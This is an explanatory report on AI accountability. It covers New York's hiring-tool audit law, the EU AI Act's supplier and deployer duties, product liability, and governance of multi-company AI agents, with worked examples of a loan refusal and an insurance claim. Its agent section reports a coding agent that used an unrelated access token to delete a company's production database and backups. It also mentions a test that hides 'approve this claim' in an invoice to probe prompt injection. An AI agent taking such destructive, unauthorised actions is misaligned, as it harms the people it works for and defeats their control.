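Employers are responsible for arranging the audit, though a supplier can commission one for its customers. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial stake in the employer or the supplier, but one of them still chooses and pays the auditor. A bank's validator could at least escalate her findings to someone with the power to restrict a model, while the New York auditor's only means of prompting action is the published summary.

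The audit need not cover age or disability, so even a perfect result would not address Mobley's age and disability claims. The auditor can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, although the summary must still give that group's numbers. The calculation also excludes applicants who do not state their race or sex.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers, which can hide a problem at one of them:

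| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Together | 270 of 600 | 290 of 600 | 0.93 |

Sellers mentions Stanford research which found that a tool can pass an audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

The largest omission comes from how the city's rules define a hiring tool. They cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit. Workday makes a very similar argument in its defence, that people make the decisions and the software only informs them.

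For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers have no such tool, have decided that their tool falls outside the rules or are ignoring them, so a missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse figures did not publish them. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and suppliers, much as Mobley's lawyers have.

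The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to make test complaints, staff misdirected 75 per cent of the calls. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was likely to miss violations, since an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that software scored her.

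## The EU AI Act: duties of suppliers and deployers

The judge in the Workday case had to decide whether laws written for employers also cover a company that supplies their software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, assigns one set of duties in advance to the supplier, which it calls the provider, and another to the deployer. An organisation that builds a system for its own use, as Amsterdam did, has both sets of duties.

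The most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems used for a purpose the Act lists, such as scoring borrowers, screening job applicants or deciding who gets welfare benefits. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

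Suppose that in 2028 the delivery driver's bank buys a new credit model from a software company instead of building one.

### The supplier and its staff

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the whole Act. The supplier's main duties are listed below. The Act mostly leaves the company to decide who carries them out, so the roles given for each duty are guesses.

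| Duty | What the supplier must do | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test against limits set beforehand, throughout the system's life | Product manager |
| Data governance | Document where the data came from and how staff prepared them, look for gaps and bias | Data wrangler |
| Technical documentation | Show how the system meets the Act's requirements, and keep this up to date | Data scientist |
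| Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Software engineers |
| Instructions and oversight | Tell deployers about accuracy and limitations, design the system so that a person can understand and override it | Product manager, domain expert |
| Quality system | Keep written policies and procedures for all this work | Compliance officer |

Suppose the supplier trains the model on 400,000 past loans, of which 16,000 went to self-employed people. The data should be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, so somebody has to check whether 16,000 loans are enough. If the model is still less accurate for the self-employed despite the team's attempts to improve it, the supplier should say so in the instructions so that the bank knows to be careful with those applicants.

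For credit scoring, the supplier also assesses its own system's compliance, with no outside assessor. The European Commission's text of *Article 17* requires procedures for testing and validation but does not require anyone other than the developers to carry them out. Since 2011, American bank regulators have been stricter about who does this work.

The last of the 13 parts of a quality system listed in Article 17 is "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for everything on the list. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a RACI table. A supplier could arguably comply by naming the head of data as responsible for data management, without saying whether that person can delay a launch or has enough staff. The company pays any fine, which can reach €15 million or, for large companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is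 more, and it decides whether anyone inside faces consequences.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models is more specific. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies should allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them should get the staff, money, information and computing power they need. A credit-model supplier could use this scheme by making the product manager the risk owner and assigning assurance to an internal auditor who did not help build the model.

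If the bank had built the model itself, it would meet most of Article 17's requirements, including the staff framework, by following the governance rules in financial services law. It would still need the AI Act's procedures for risk management, post-launch monitoring and incident reporting.

### The bank and its loan officers

The Act also sets requirements for who oversees a system in use. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the bank to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The 2026 amendments softened the general duty to train staff about AI, so organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out, however, that the stricter rule for overseers of high-risk systems remains. A bank that names its loan officers as overseers and then penalises them for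 every override would struggle to argue that they have authority.

The bank must use the model according to the instructions and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. If the bank controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 26 does not explicitly require the data to be accurate, and the driver's monthly income is relevant to a loan even when it is mislabelled as annual. So she would have a better argument under data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate.

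Before first using the model, the bank has to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment describes:

- how, how often and for how long the bank will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what could harm them
- who will oversee it
- what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The bank's fundamental rights impact assessment should include the supplier's warning about the self-employed and a plan for dealing with it. The bank then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Since the amendments, the bank can copy or cross-refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment. This saves work, but a bank could easily paste in text about data security that does not address who gets refused. Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment,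 but most private employers that use hiring software don't have to.

Once the model is running, the bank monitors it. If the bank has reason to think the model presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the supplier and the authority and suspend use. It must also report any serious incident immediately, first to the supplier and then to the authority. The supplier must investigate the incident and generally has to report it within 15 days of learning of it. The supplier may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authority.

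Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the model refused women more often than men with the same finances, that could qualify. The driver's case is less clear. The bank could say she suffered only a financial loss, which is not on the list, and she could reply that using false data about her breached her right to data protection. A special rule lets banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

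### One refusal and its records

On 6 March 2028 the bank sends the driver's details to the model, which runs on the supplier's servers. The bank gives her annual income as €3,000 instead of €36,000. The model returns a low score, and the loan officer rejects her application.

| Record | Who holds it | Minimum period under the Act | Who may demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and quality system | Supplier | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Market surveillance authority |
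| Training and test data | Supplier | None stated | Market surveillance authority |
| Log of inputs received, model version and score | Supplier | 6 months | Market surveillance authority |
| Log of figures sent, score received and officer's action | Bank | As long as financial services law requires | Normally the bank's financial supervisor |
| Impact assessment | Bank | None stated | The bank sends the results to the authority |
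| Income tables | Bank | None stated | The driver can request her own data under data protection law |

An equality body that suspects discrimination can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority under the amended Act. The authority gets them from the supplier or bank if necessary. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws to ask the supplier or bank directly. The driver can complain to the authority, but the Act does not entitle her to see the logs.

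The logs may not contain everything in the table. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the rule that logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after launch and monitor its operation. The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. The supplier of a credit-scoring system has to work out which events are relevant.

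Suppliers also have some discretion over how long they keep logs. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, they must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the supplier treats six months as enough, it can delete the driver's entry on 6 September. She might not discover the error until October, when another lender asks why her income is so low. Six months seems too short for a model that decides on five-year loans.

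### Explaining a decision without the evidence

The Act gives the driver a right to a clear explanation from the bank of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and the consumer credit directive gives consumers a similar right. If the bank treats the van as a business purchase, that directive may not cover her, and she would have to rely on the AI Act.

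In her case the bank can find the answer without help, because its log shows that it sent €3,000 and its tables show where that figure came from. If the bank had correctly sent €36,000 and the supplier's software had divided it by twelve, the bank's records would show only a normal income going out and a very low score coming back. The loan officer could explain that the score was too low but couldn't explain why.

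Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that a company's records often show the inputs and outputs of an AI service but leave out the version, settings and thresholds that produced a particular result. Suppliers also update the models they host, so a bank that investigates a March decision in October may be testing a different model.

The Act does little to help the bank get this evidence. The supplier must provide instructions, including how to collect and interpret logs where relevant, but no provision expressly lets an ordinary deployer demand the supplier's own logs or technical documentation, so the bank has to negotiate for them. A sensible contract would require the supplier to send the model version with every score, keep its logs for as long as the bank keeps its own, and help with complaints by a fixed deadline. A small lender may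 lack the bargaining power to get those terms, but it would still owe its customers the same explanation.

### When a deployer becomes a supplier

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, the bank takes on the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. A modification is substantial if the supplier did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose.

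| What the bank does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Raises the cut-off score within the range in the instructions | Remains a deployer |
| Retrains the model on its own customers, as the supplier planned and assessed | Remains a deployer |
| Adds phone-bill records that the supplier never tested | Becomes the supplier if this affects compliance |
| Puts its own brand on the model | Becomes the supplier, although a contract can divide the duties differently |
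| Uses a marketing model to decide who gets a loan | Becomes the supplier of a high-risk system |

The American hospitals that trained Epic's revised sepsis model on their own patients would face this question in Europe, and the answer would depend largely on which changes Epic had planned for. Routine changes will produce many disputed cases. The think-tank paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) stresses how often AI systems change and notes that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how companies divide responsibilities.

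When the bank becomes the supplier, the original supplier loses that status for the modified system but must still cooperate with the bank. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. They also allow fines for refusing. A bank that alters the model therefore gains a legal right to information that a bank using it as sold must negotiate for.

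An original supplier does not have to hand over documents if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Makers of general business software have good reason to put this restriction in their terms. A bank that ignored it would have all the duties of a supplier but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

### The new dates

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
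| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act outside the high-risk rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The 2030 deadline applies to public-sector systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, although the law firm Cooley describes it as an extended deadline for all public-sector systems.

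The postponement covers the chapter with most of the duties. The right to an explanation and the duty to report incidents are in another chapter, which has applied since August 2026. However, both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. It is doubtful, then, whether the driver could have used the right to an explanation in 2026.

The legislators gave two main reasons for waiting: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing compliance. Suppliers would have had to prove that they met requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy without an agreed way of measuring it, and at a higher cost than expected. Small suppliers would probably have struggled most, since they can't afford to build a compliance system and then rebuild it when the standard arrives.

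That is a good argument for postponing the technical requirements but a weaker one for postponing deployers' duties. A bank can train its loan officers, give them authority to overrule a score and write down whom the model might harm without a European standard. The legislators could have started those duties on time, although overseers would have had less guidance until suppliers produced proper instructions. Applicants must now rely on other laws for 16 months longer than planned.

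The treatment of existing systems is a more serious problem. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells its first copy on 1 December 2027 can sell identical copies to other banks in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. This encourages suppliers to launch early and then avoid improvements. But credit models become less accurate as the economy changes, so banks will want new versions. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on when retraining counts as a significant change of design.

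CERRE explains that the European Commission originally proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are late again, companies will face the same difficulty in 2027. Guidance on monitoring systems after launch is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

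### The missing standards

If a supplier follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025.

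The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the standard's listing in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October 2026. Suppliers can use it to set up the quality management system that Article 17 requires, including the framework of staff responsibilities. The other standards were still in development that month, so suppliers had no harmonised standard for logging to consult when deciding what to record about each loan application.

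The EU standards for AI will settle much of what the Act means in practice, and the bodies that write them are not elected. On 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for these bodies to work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Product liability and withheld evidence

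Another EU law, the new Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), gives some injured people access to a supplier's evidence. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that go on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

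Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose a patient in a European hospital suffers kidney damage after a new sepsis model fails to raise an alert. The case could go as follows:

1. She shows that her claim is plausible, for instance with test results that met the criteria for sepsis six hours before anyone treated her.
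2. The court orders the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as its validation results and her scores. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the supplier fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the model was defective.
4. The supplier can try to rebut that presumption.

She would still have to show that the defect caused her injury. A court can presume that causal link too, if she has established the defect and her injury is typical of it. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

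The supplier has to disclose only evidence at its disposal. Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but under the AI Act a supplier may be able to delete logs after six months. If it lawfully deleted the patient's scores before she complained, it could argue that it had withheld nothing. She might then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, or on any copy the hospital had kept.

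The driver cannot use the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exclusions for professional use. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan or a rejected job application. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in a wider range of damages claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

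## AI agents built on another company's model

The EU AI Act divides most of its duties between one supplier and one deployer, but an AI agent often depends on more than two companies. An agent is software that uses a language model to plan how to reach a goal, call tools such as databases and payment systems, and act on what they return. The company that trains the model seldom writes the agent's instructions or holds the data the agent uses.

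Suppose a pipe bursts in a homeowner's kitchen and she claims £8,400 from her insurer. The insurer's claims agent reads her form, her policy and her plumber's report, looks up repair prices, and proposes a payment or a refusal. Four companies have a part in this:

- A model developer trains the language model and updates it.
- A software firm chose that model, wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to its tools.
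- A data company runs the database of repair prices.
- The insurer supplies the policies and customer records, sets limits on the agent and employs the claims handlers.

One instruction is to refuse claims for gradual damage, such as damage from a slow leak. The plumber wrote that the pipe had corroded for some time before it burst. For a year the agent treated claims like this as sudden damage and proposed payment. Then the model developer released a new version, the software firm switched to it, and the agent began to treat such claims as gradual damage. It proposes refusing this claim, a claims handler approves the refusal, and the homeowner gets nothing.

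Nobody altered the instruction, and the new version may well be better overall. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that harm can arise from how several companies' choices interact, even if each choice was reasonable. It also points out that the user sets an agent's goal but the agent determines the means. The driver's bank knew that its credit model would return a score for an application, whereas the insurer cannot list every sequence of steps its agent might take.

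More steps also mean more chances of error. If the agent takes 12 steps on each claim and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will complete about 89 per cent of claims (0.99¹²) without a mistake. A wrong repair price early on can also distort every later step.

### Limits on what an agent can do

American bank regulators left AI agents out of their 2026 guidance, but Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the framework on 22 January 2026, and compliance is voluntary, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

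The agency's first recommendation is to decide what an agent can do before deciding who will watch it. The risk depends on which systems the agent can reach, whether it can change data or only read it, how easily someone can reverse its actions, and how freely it chooses its steps. An agent should have only the tools and data its task requires. The claims agent needs to read the homeowner's file and search repair prices, but not to open other customers' files or change anyone's bank details.

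IMDA prefers limits built into the system to limits written in the agent's instructions. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 that illustrates the difference. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database and the backups. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a routine task to a coding agent from the company Cursor that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, the agent encountered a mismatch in login credentials and responded by deleting a storage volume at a fourth company, Railway. It did so using an access token, which works like a password, from a file unrelated to its task.

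This is largely Crane's own account, and he had some reason to stress the other companies' part. But the token clearly mattered, because one without permission to delete would have stopped the agent, while an instruction never to delete anything might not have.

### Whose authority the agent uses

A company can trace an agent's actions only if it can tell its agents apart. IMDA therefore recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, linking that identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and keeping all the identities in a central register. The company should also record whether an agent is acting independently or on behalf of a particular employee, since the same agent may do both at different times.

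As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a claims handler can approve payments of up to £5,000, an agent acting for her should not be able to pay the homeowner £8,400. Permissions should generally expire and not pass from one agent to another. Existing identity systems typically assume a single user with fixed permissions, so they work poorly when an agent acts for several people at once or creates other agents to help it.

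Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company whose payroll agent is one of the framework's case studies, sets the agent's limits each month. The head of human resources issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent can use, the rules for expenses and the most it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt. The agent never receives the actual salaries or bank details. An insurer could issue a similar credential for each claim, with a limit on the payment. The case study is the company's own description and includes no results, so it shows that the design is feasible but not how well it works.

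### When a person must approve

People cannot check everything an agent does. If the insurer receives 500 claims a day and the agent takes 12 steps on each, handlers would need 50 hours a day to approve all 6,000 steps at 30 seconds each. If they approved only refusals and payments above £1,000, and there were 150 of those a day, they could spend five minutes on each and would need 12.5 hours in total.

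IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as a search in a system outside the agent's normal work. For a homeowner, the high-stakes decision is a refused claim, but an insurer that sets its own rules might require approval only for large payments, because it loses money on a wrong payment and usually not on a wrong refusal.

Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its AI agent handles about 60 per cent of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample. An engineer must approve the agent's work on another 30 per cent. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. An insurer might use the same tiers for small payments, refusals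 and injury claims.

A request for approval should be short and make the risk plain. In the homeowner's case, the handler needs to see that the refusal depends on one sentence in the plumber's report, and to be able to open the report. For high-risk actions, the insurer can also make her write down her reason. The agency suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, because very few overrides or very fast approvals can mean they have stopped checking the requests. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default. For the claims agent, that has to mean leaving the claim open, not rejecting it.

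### What each group does

IMDA gives an illustrative division of duties between four groups. The last column applies it to the claims agent.

| Group | Duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers: board, executives, heads of department | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and the route for escalating problems | Allow the agent to handle home claims but not injury claims |
| Product teams | Define requirements, build, test and monitor the agent, teach people to use it | Rerun old claims whenever the model changes |
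| Security staff | Set minimum safeguards, look for weaknesses by attacking the system | Hide the words "approve this claim" in an invoice and see what the agent does |
| Users | Use the agent responsibly, attend training, report faults promptly | Report that refusals of burst-pipe claims have risen |

The people who build the system also test it, as in the British guidance. Security staff provide some independent scrutiny, but they mainly look for attacks, and no attacker caused the homeowner's refusal. PwC Singapore's division of duties for an agent that drafts reports is better in this respect, because a separate risk team advises on the assessment and controls. PwC also names a "use case owner", who remains accountable for how staff use the agent.

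IMDA's guidance is for organisations that deploy agents, so the model developer is not one of the four groups. These organisations have to deal with outside companies through contracts. IMDA advises them to agree on each party's obligations for security, performance and data protection, and to ask for features such as logs of tool calls. If a supplier refuses, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

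### Testing and monitoring

An agent can reach the correct answer through improper steps. The claims agent might propose the right payment after opening a neighbour's file, so testers should check which tools it called, with what permissions and in what order, and whether it asks for approval when it should.

An agent can respond differently to the same input, so one successful test is weak evidence that it is reliable. If the agent wrongly refuses a particular claim in one run out of 50, a single test will miss the fault 98 per cent of the time. The team would need to run that claim 149 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

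Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it put irrelevant personal details into the application, a fault that nobody would notice from the outcome alone. In its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes treated those details as relevant or assumed that it had to include everything it had received. A claims agent with the same fault might tell a builder about the homeowner's health.

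After launch, IMDA recommends a gradual rollout, alerts for events such as unauthorised access attempts, and logs that nobody can delete. It also wants organisations to decide in advance which changes, including model updates, require a fresh review. That safeguard would have given the homeowner the best chance. If the software firm had rerun last year's burst-pipe claims on the new version before switching, it would probably have seen refusals jump.

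### The log of one action

The Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), wants customers and the regulator alike to be able to find out "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result", as Reed and colleagues quote it. To answer that for the homeowner, the log of the refusal must contain at least five things:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
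| Instruction | "Settle claim 4471", instruction set 3.4 with the rule on gradual damage, model version of 12 May | What was the agent's task, and which model carried it out? |
| Permission | Agent 07, for the home claims department. Can read claim 4471 and propose a refusal, can send one only after approval | Did it have the authority? |
| Tool call | Send decision letter: claim 4471, refused, gradual damage | What exactly did it do? |
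| Result | Letter sent at 14.06, claim closed | What happened? |
| Approver | The handler's name, approval at 14.05, the request as she saw it, her written reason | Who allowed it, and on what information? |

The insurer can keep most of this record without the model developer's help, because the tool calls pass through systems that the insurer or the software firm controls. But it needs the developer or the software firm to tell it the model version.

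The insurer can also store the agent's written reasoning, but should not treat it as the explanation. A language model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning on request, and Reed and colleagues warn that this account need not have any connection to the truth. Reviewers could check the recruitment tool that scored the analyst at 53 by repeating its calculation, but here they have to run the claim many times on both the old and new versions of the model. If the old version refuses the claim in 2 runs out of 50 and the new one in 46, the update is the likely cause. This works only if the old version is still available, so the insurer's contract should require that.

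### One named owner

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the technology industry, wants a single party to be responsible for an AI system, however autonomous it is. IT Brief UK quotes his reason: "Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI". A single responsible party would help the homeowner, who otherwise has to work out which of four companies to blame. British financial regulation already does this in part by making certain senior managers personally responsible for meeting the regulator's standards.

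Critics doubt that a named person can do the job. Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer at the security company SentinelOne, told Fortune (2026) that agents can produce so much work to audit "that you can't truly be accountable". In a June 2026 video from MIT Sloan Management Review, transcribed by Shimabukuro (2026), remarks by the management scholar Thomas Davenport appear under the heading "Human oversight is becoming performative". Reed and colleagues cite the legal argument that accountability makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and control. The Mills Review also identified a potential gap here, because responsible individuals may be unable to meaningfully control what an agent does.

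Suppose the insurer names its head of home claims as the agent's owner. She cannot read 6,000 log entries a day, nobody told her about the new model version, and only the software firm can edit the instructions. If she takes the blame for the refusal, she is in the moral crumple zone, meaning she is held responsible for a failure she had little control over.

The critics are right that the agent's owner cannot answer for each of its actions in the way a handler answers for a decision of her own. The agent still needs an owner, so she should be given more power over it. She could have notice of every model update before it takes effect, access to the logs, and a switch that sends all claims back to human handlers. A regulator could then fairly ask her why the agent kept running for six weeks after refusals doubled. Even a clear owner may not prevent harm, though. At PocketOS, the agent's owner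 could not protect his database, although nobody had a better claim to that role than Crane, who ran the company and had set the agent to work himself.

### Dividing responsibility by knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues propose to allocate responsibility "according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". The regulated business that uses the agent would still be primarily responsible. For the kitchen claim, the division might look like this:

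| Who | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | What would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Released the new version | General test results, but not how insurers use the model | When to withdraw the old version | Giving customers notice and time to test |
| Software firm | Left "gradual damage" undefined and switched versions | How the agent applies the rule | Instructions and choice of version | Rerunning old claims first |
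| Insurer | Let the agent propose refusals | What its policies cover | Permissions and approvals | Insisting on a test before any update |
| Claims handler | Approved the refusal | This claim, if she had the report | This decision | Reading the report |

On these facts, the software firm had the best chance to prevent the harm, and the data company had no part in it. The homeowner can still go to the insurer, which can try to recover its costs from the software firm.

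For cases without an agreed measure of performance, the paper suggests asking whether the AI did at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. If a competent handler would have paid for the burst pipe, the agent fell short. This test is easy to understand, and other handlers could give evidence on it.

The proposal depends on information, such as test results, that a supplier may regard as confidential and that the insurer may not know to ask for. The FCA's outsourcing rules offer a partial template. A regulated firm must ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could materially affect the service, and that the firm, its auditors and the regulator can access the data they need. A model update that changes how the agent reads policies could plausibly count as such a development.

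A company that monitors its agent closely also collects evidence of its own failures, so Reed and colleagues expect companies to prefer not to know. Their criteria reduce this problem because an insurer that could have checked its refusal rate is treated as more able to prevent harm, even if it never checked. Microsoft, which supplies AI services, funded the research. The paper's position that the user should remain primarily responsible serves Microsoft's interests, although the paper also calls for more regulation of suppliers.

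### California's bar on blaming the AI

If the homeowner lived in California and sued, the state's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) would stop the model developer, the software firm and the insurer from arguing that the agent had refused the claim autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed a labour federation among the bill's supporters, and the technology group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce as its opponents.

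In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority argued that the discrimination came from a poorly understood model and that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

AB 316 removes the defence that the AI agent acted by itself, but the homeowner would still have to prove her case. If she sued for negligence, for example, she would have to show that a company failed to take ordinary care and that this caused her loss. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and some legal scholars think most AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. This argument is close to the defence that AB 316 removes, so judges will have to decide how far to allow it.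 A record that the software firm skipped its tests would make the argument much less convincing.

The statute also leaves open how to divide the blame between the companies. A court could divide it based on what each company knew, what it controlled and how able it was to prevent the harm.

### The model suppliers' auditors

The homeowner and her insurer cannot inspect the model itself, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company will also form an internal team with the same task, and that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. The promises come from a voluntary accord on internal controls,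 audits and board oversight that the companies signed with President Trump in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The auditors' job, to "monitor model safety", is defined too broadly to establish what they will be able to examine. The companies' standards for internal controls are not due until January, after the deadline for hiring. An auditor who can test unreleased models, read incident reports and question staff could find problems that a company had missed or played down. An auditor who receives only finished documents would be in much the same position as the Ombudsman in the Robodebt case, who had the crucial legal advice but accepted a false account of it.

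Britain has legal powers that could apply to some of the same suppliers. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Reed and colleagues expect the major model developers to become candidates as banks and insurers come to depend on them. A designated company must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption and undergo regulatory review. These powers are meant for failures that affect many firms at once, so they would be unlikely to catch an update that led one insurer to refuse burst-pipe claims.

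## What studies find about teams and human reviewers

Written schemes set out what each role should do. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed thousands of practitioners to learn what people in those roles actually do, and have run experiments on how well people check a machine's output.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how company staff handle the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI. It includes only peer-reviewed research that involved practitioners directly and was published by August 2025, found by searching databases in computing and other fields and following up citations.

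This evidence comes mainly from people describing their own work to researchers. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies and controlled experiments in only two. The review leaves out studies that looked only at public agencies, so its findings are more likely to apply to a bank than to a welfare office. Most of the research focuses on engineers, user researchers and specialists in responsible AI. Researchers have given less attention to product managers, compliance officers and executives, although the British guidance relies heavily on them.

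### Duties without the means to carry them out

Deng and colleagues found progress. In the earlier studies, staff who tested a model for bias often did so on their own initiative or in response to a public scandal. Since 2023, many practitioners have described standard tests, specialist jobs and regular documentation. But more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than building and launching AI, and more than 120 found that the people assigned to it often lacked the expertise.

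Product teams often set the timetable and budget for fairness testers, who therefore run only superficial checks. Leaders tend to resist checks that would delay a launch, and some employees avoid the work because other projects offer them more resources. Incentives can help, though. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets, and their staff have kept it up even though it is laborious.

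The wrong target can make things worse. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK and heard that company bonuses often depended on goals such as getting a system certified, which gave employees a reason to do the minimum or even lie. Two participants described financial pressure on auditors to approve systems, and some auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. New York's bias auditors have a similar conflict of interest because an employer or supplier chooses and pays them.

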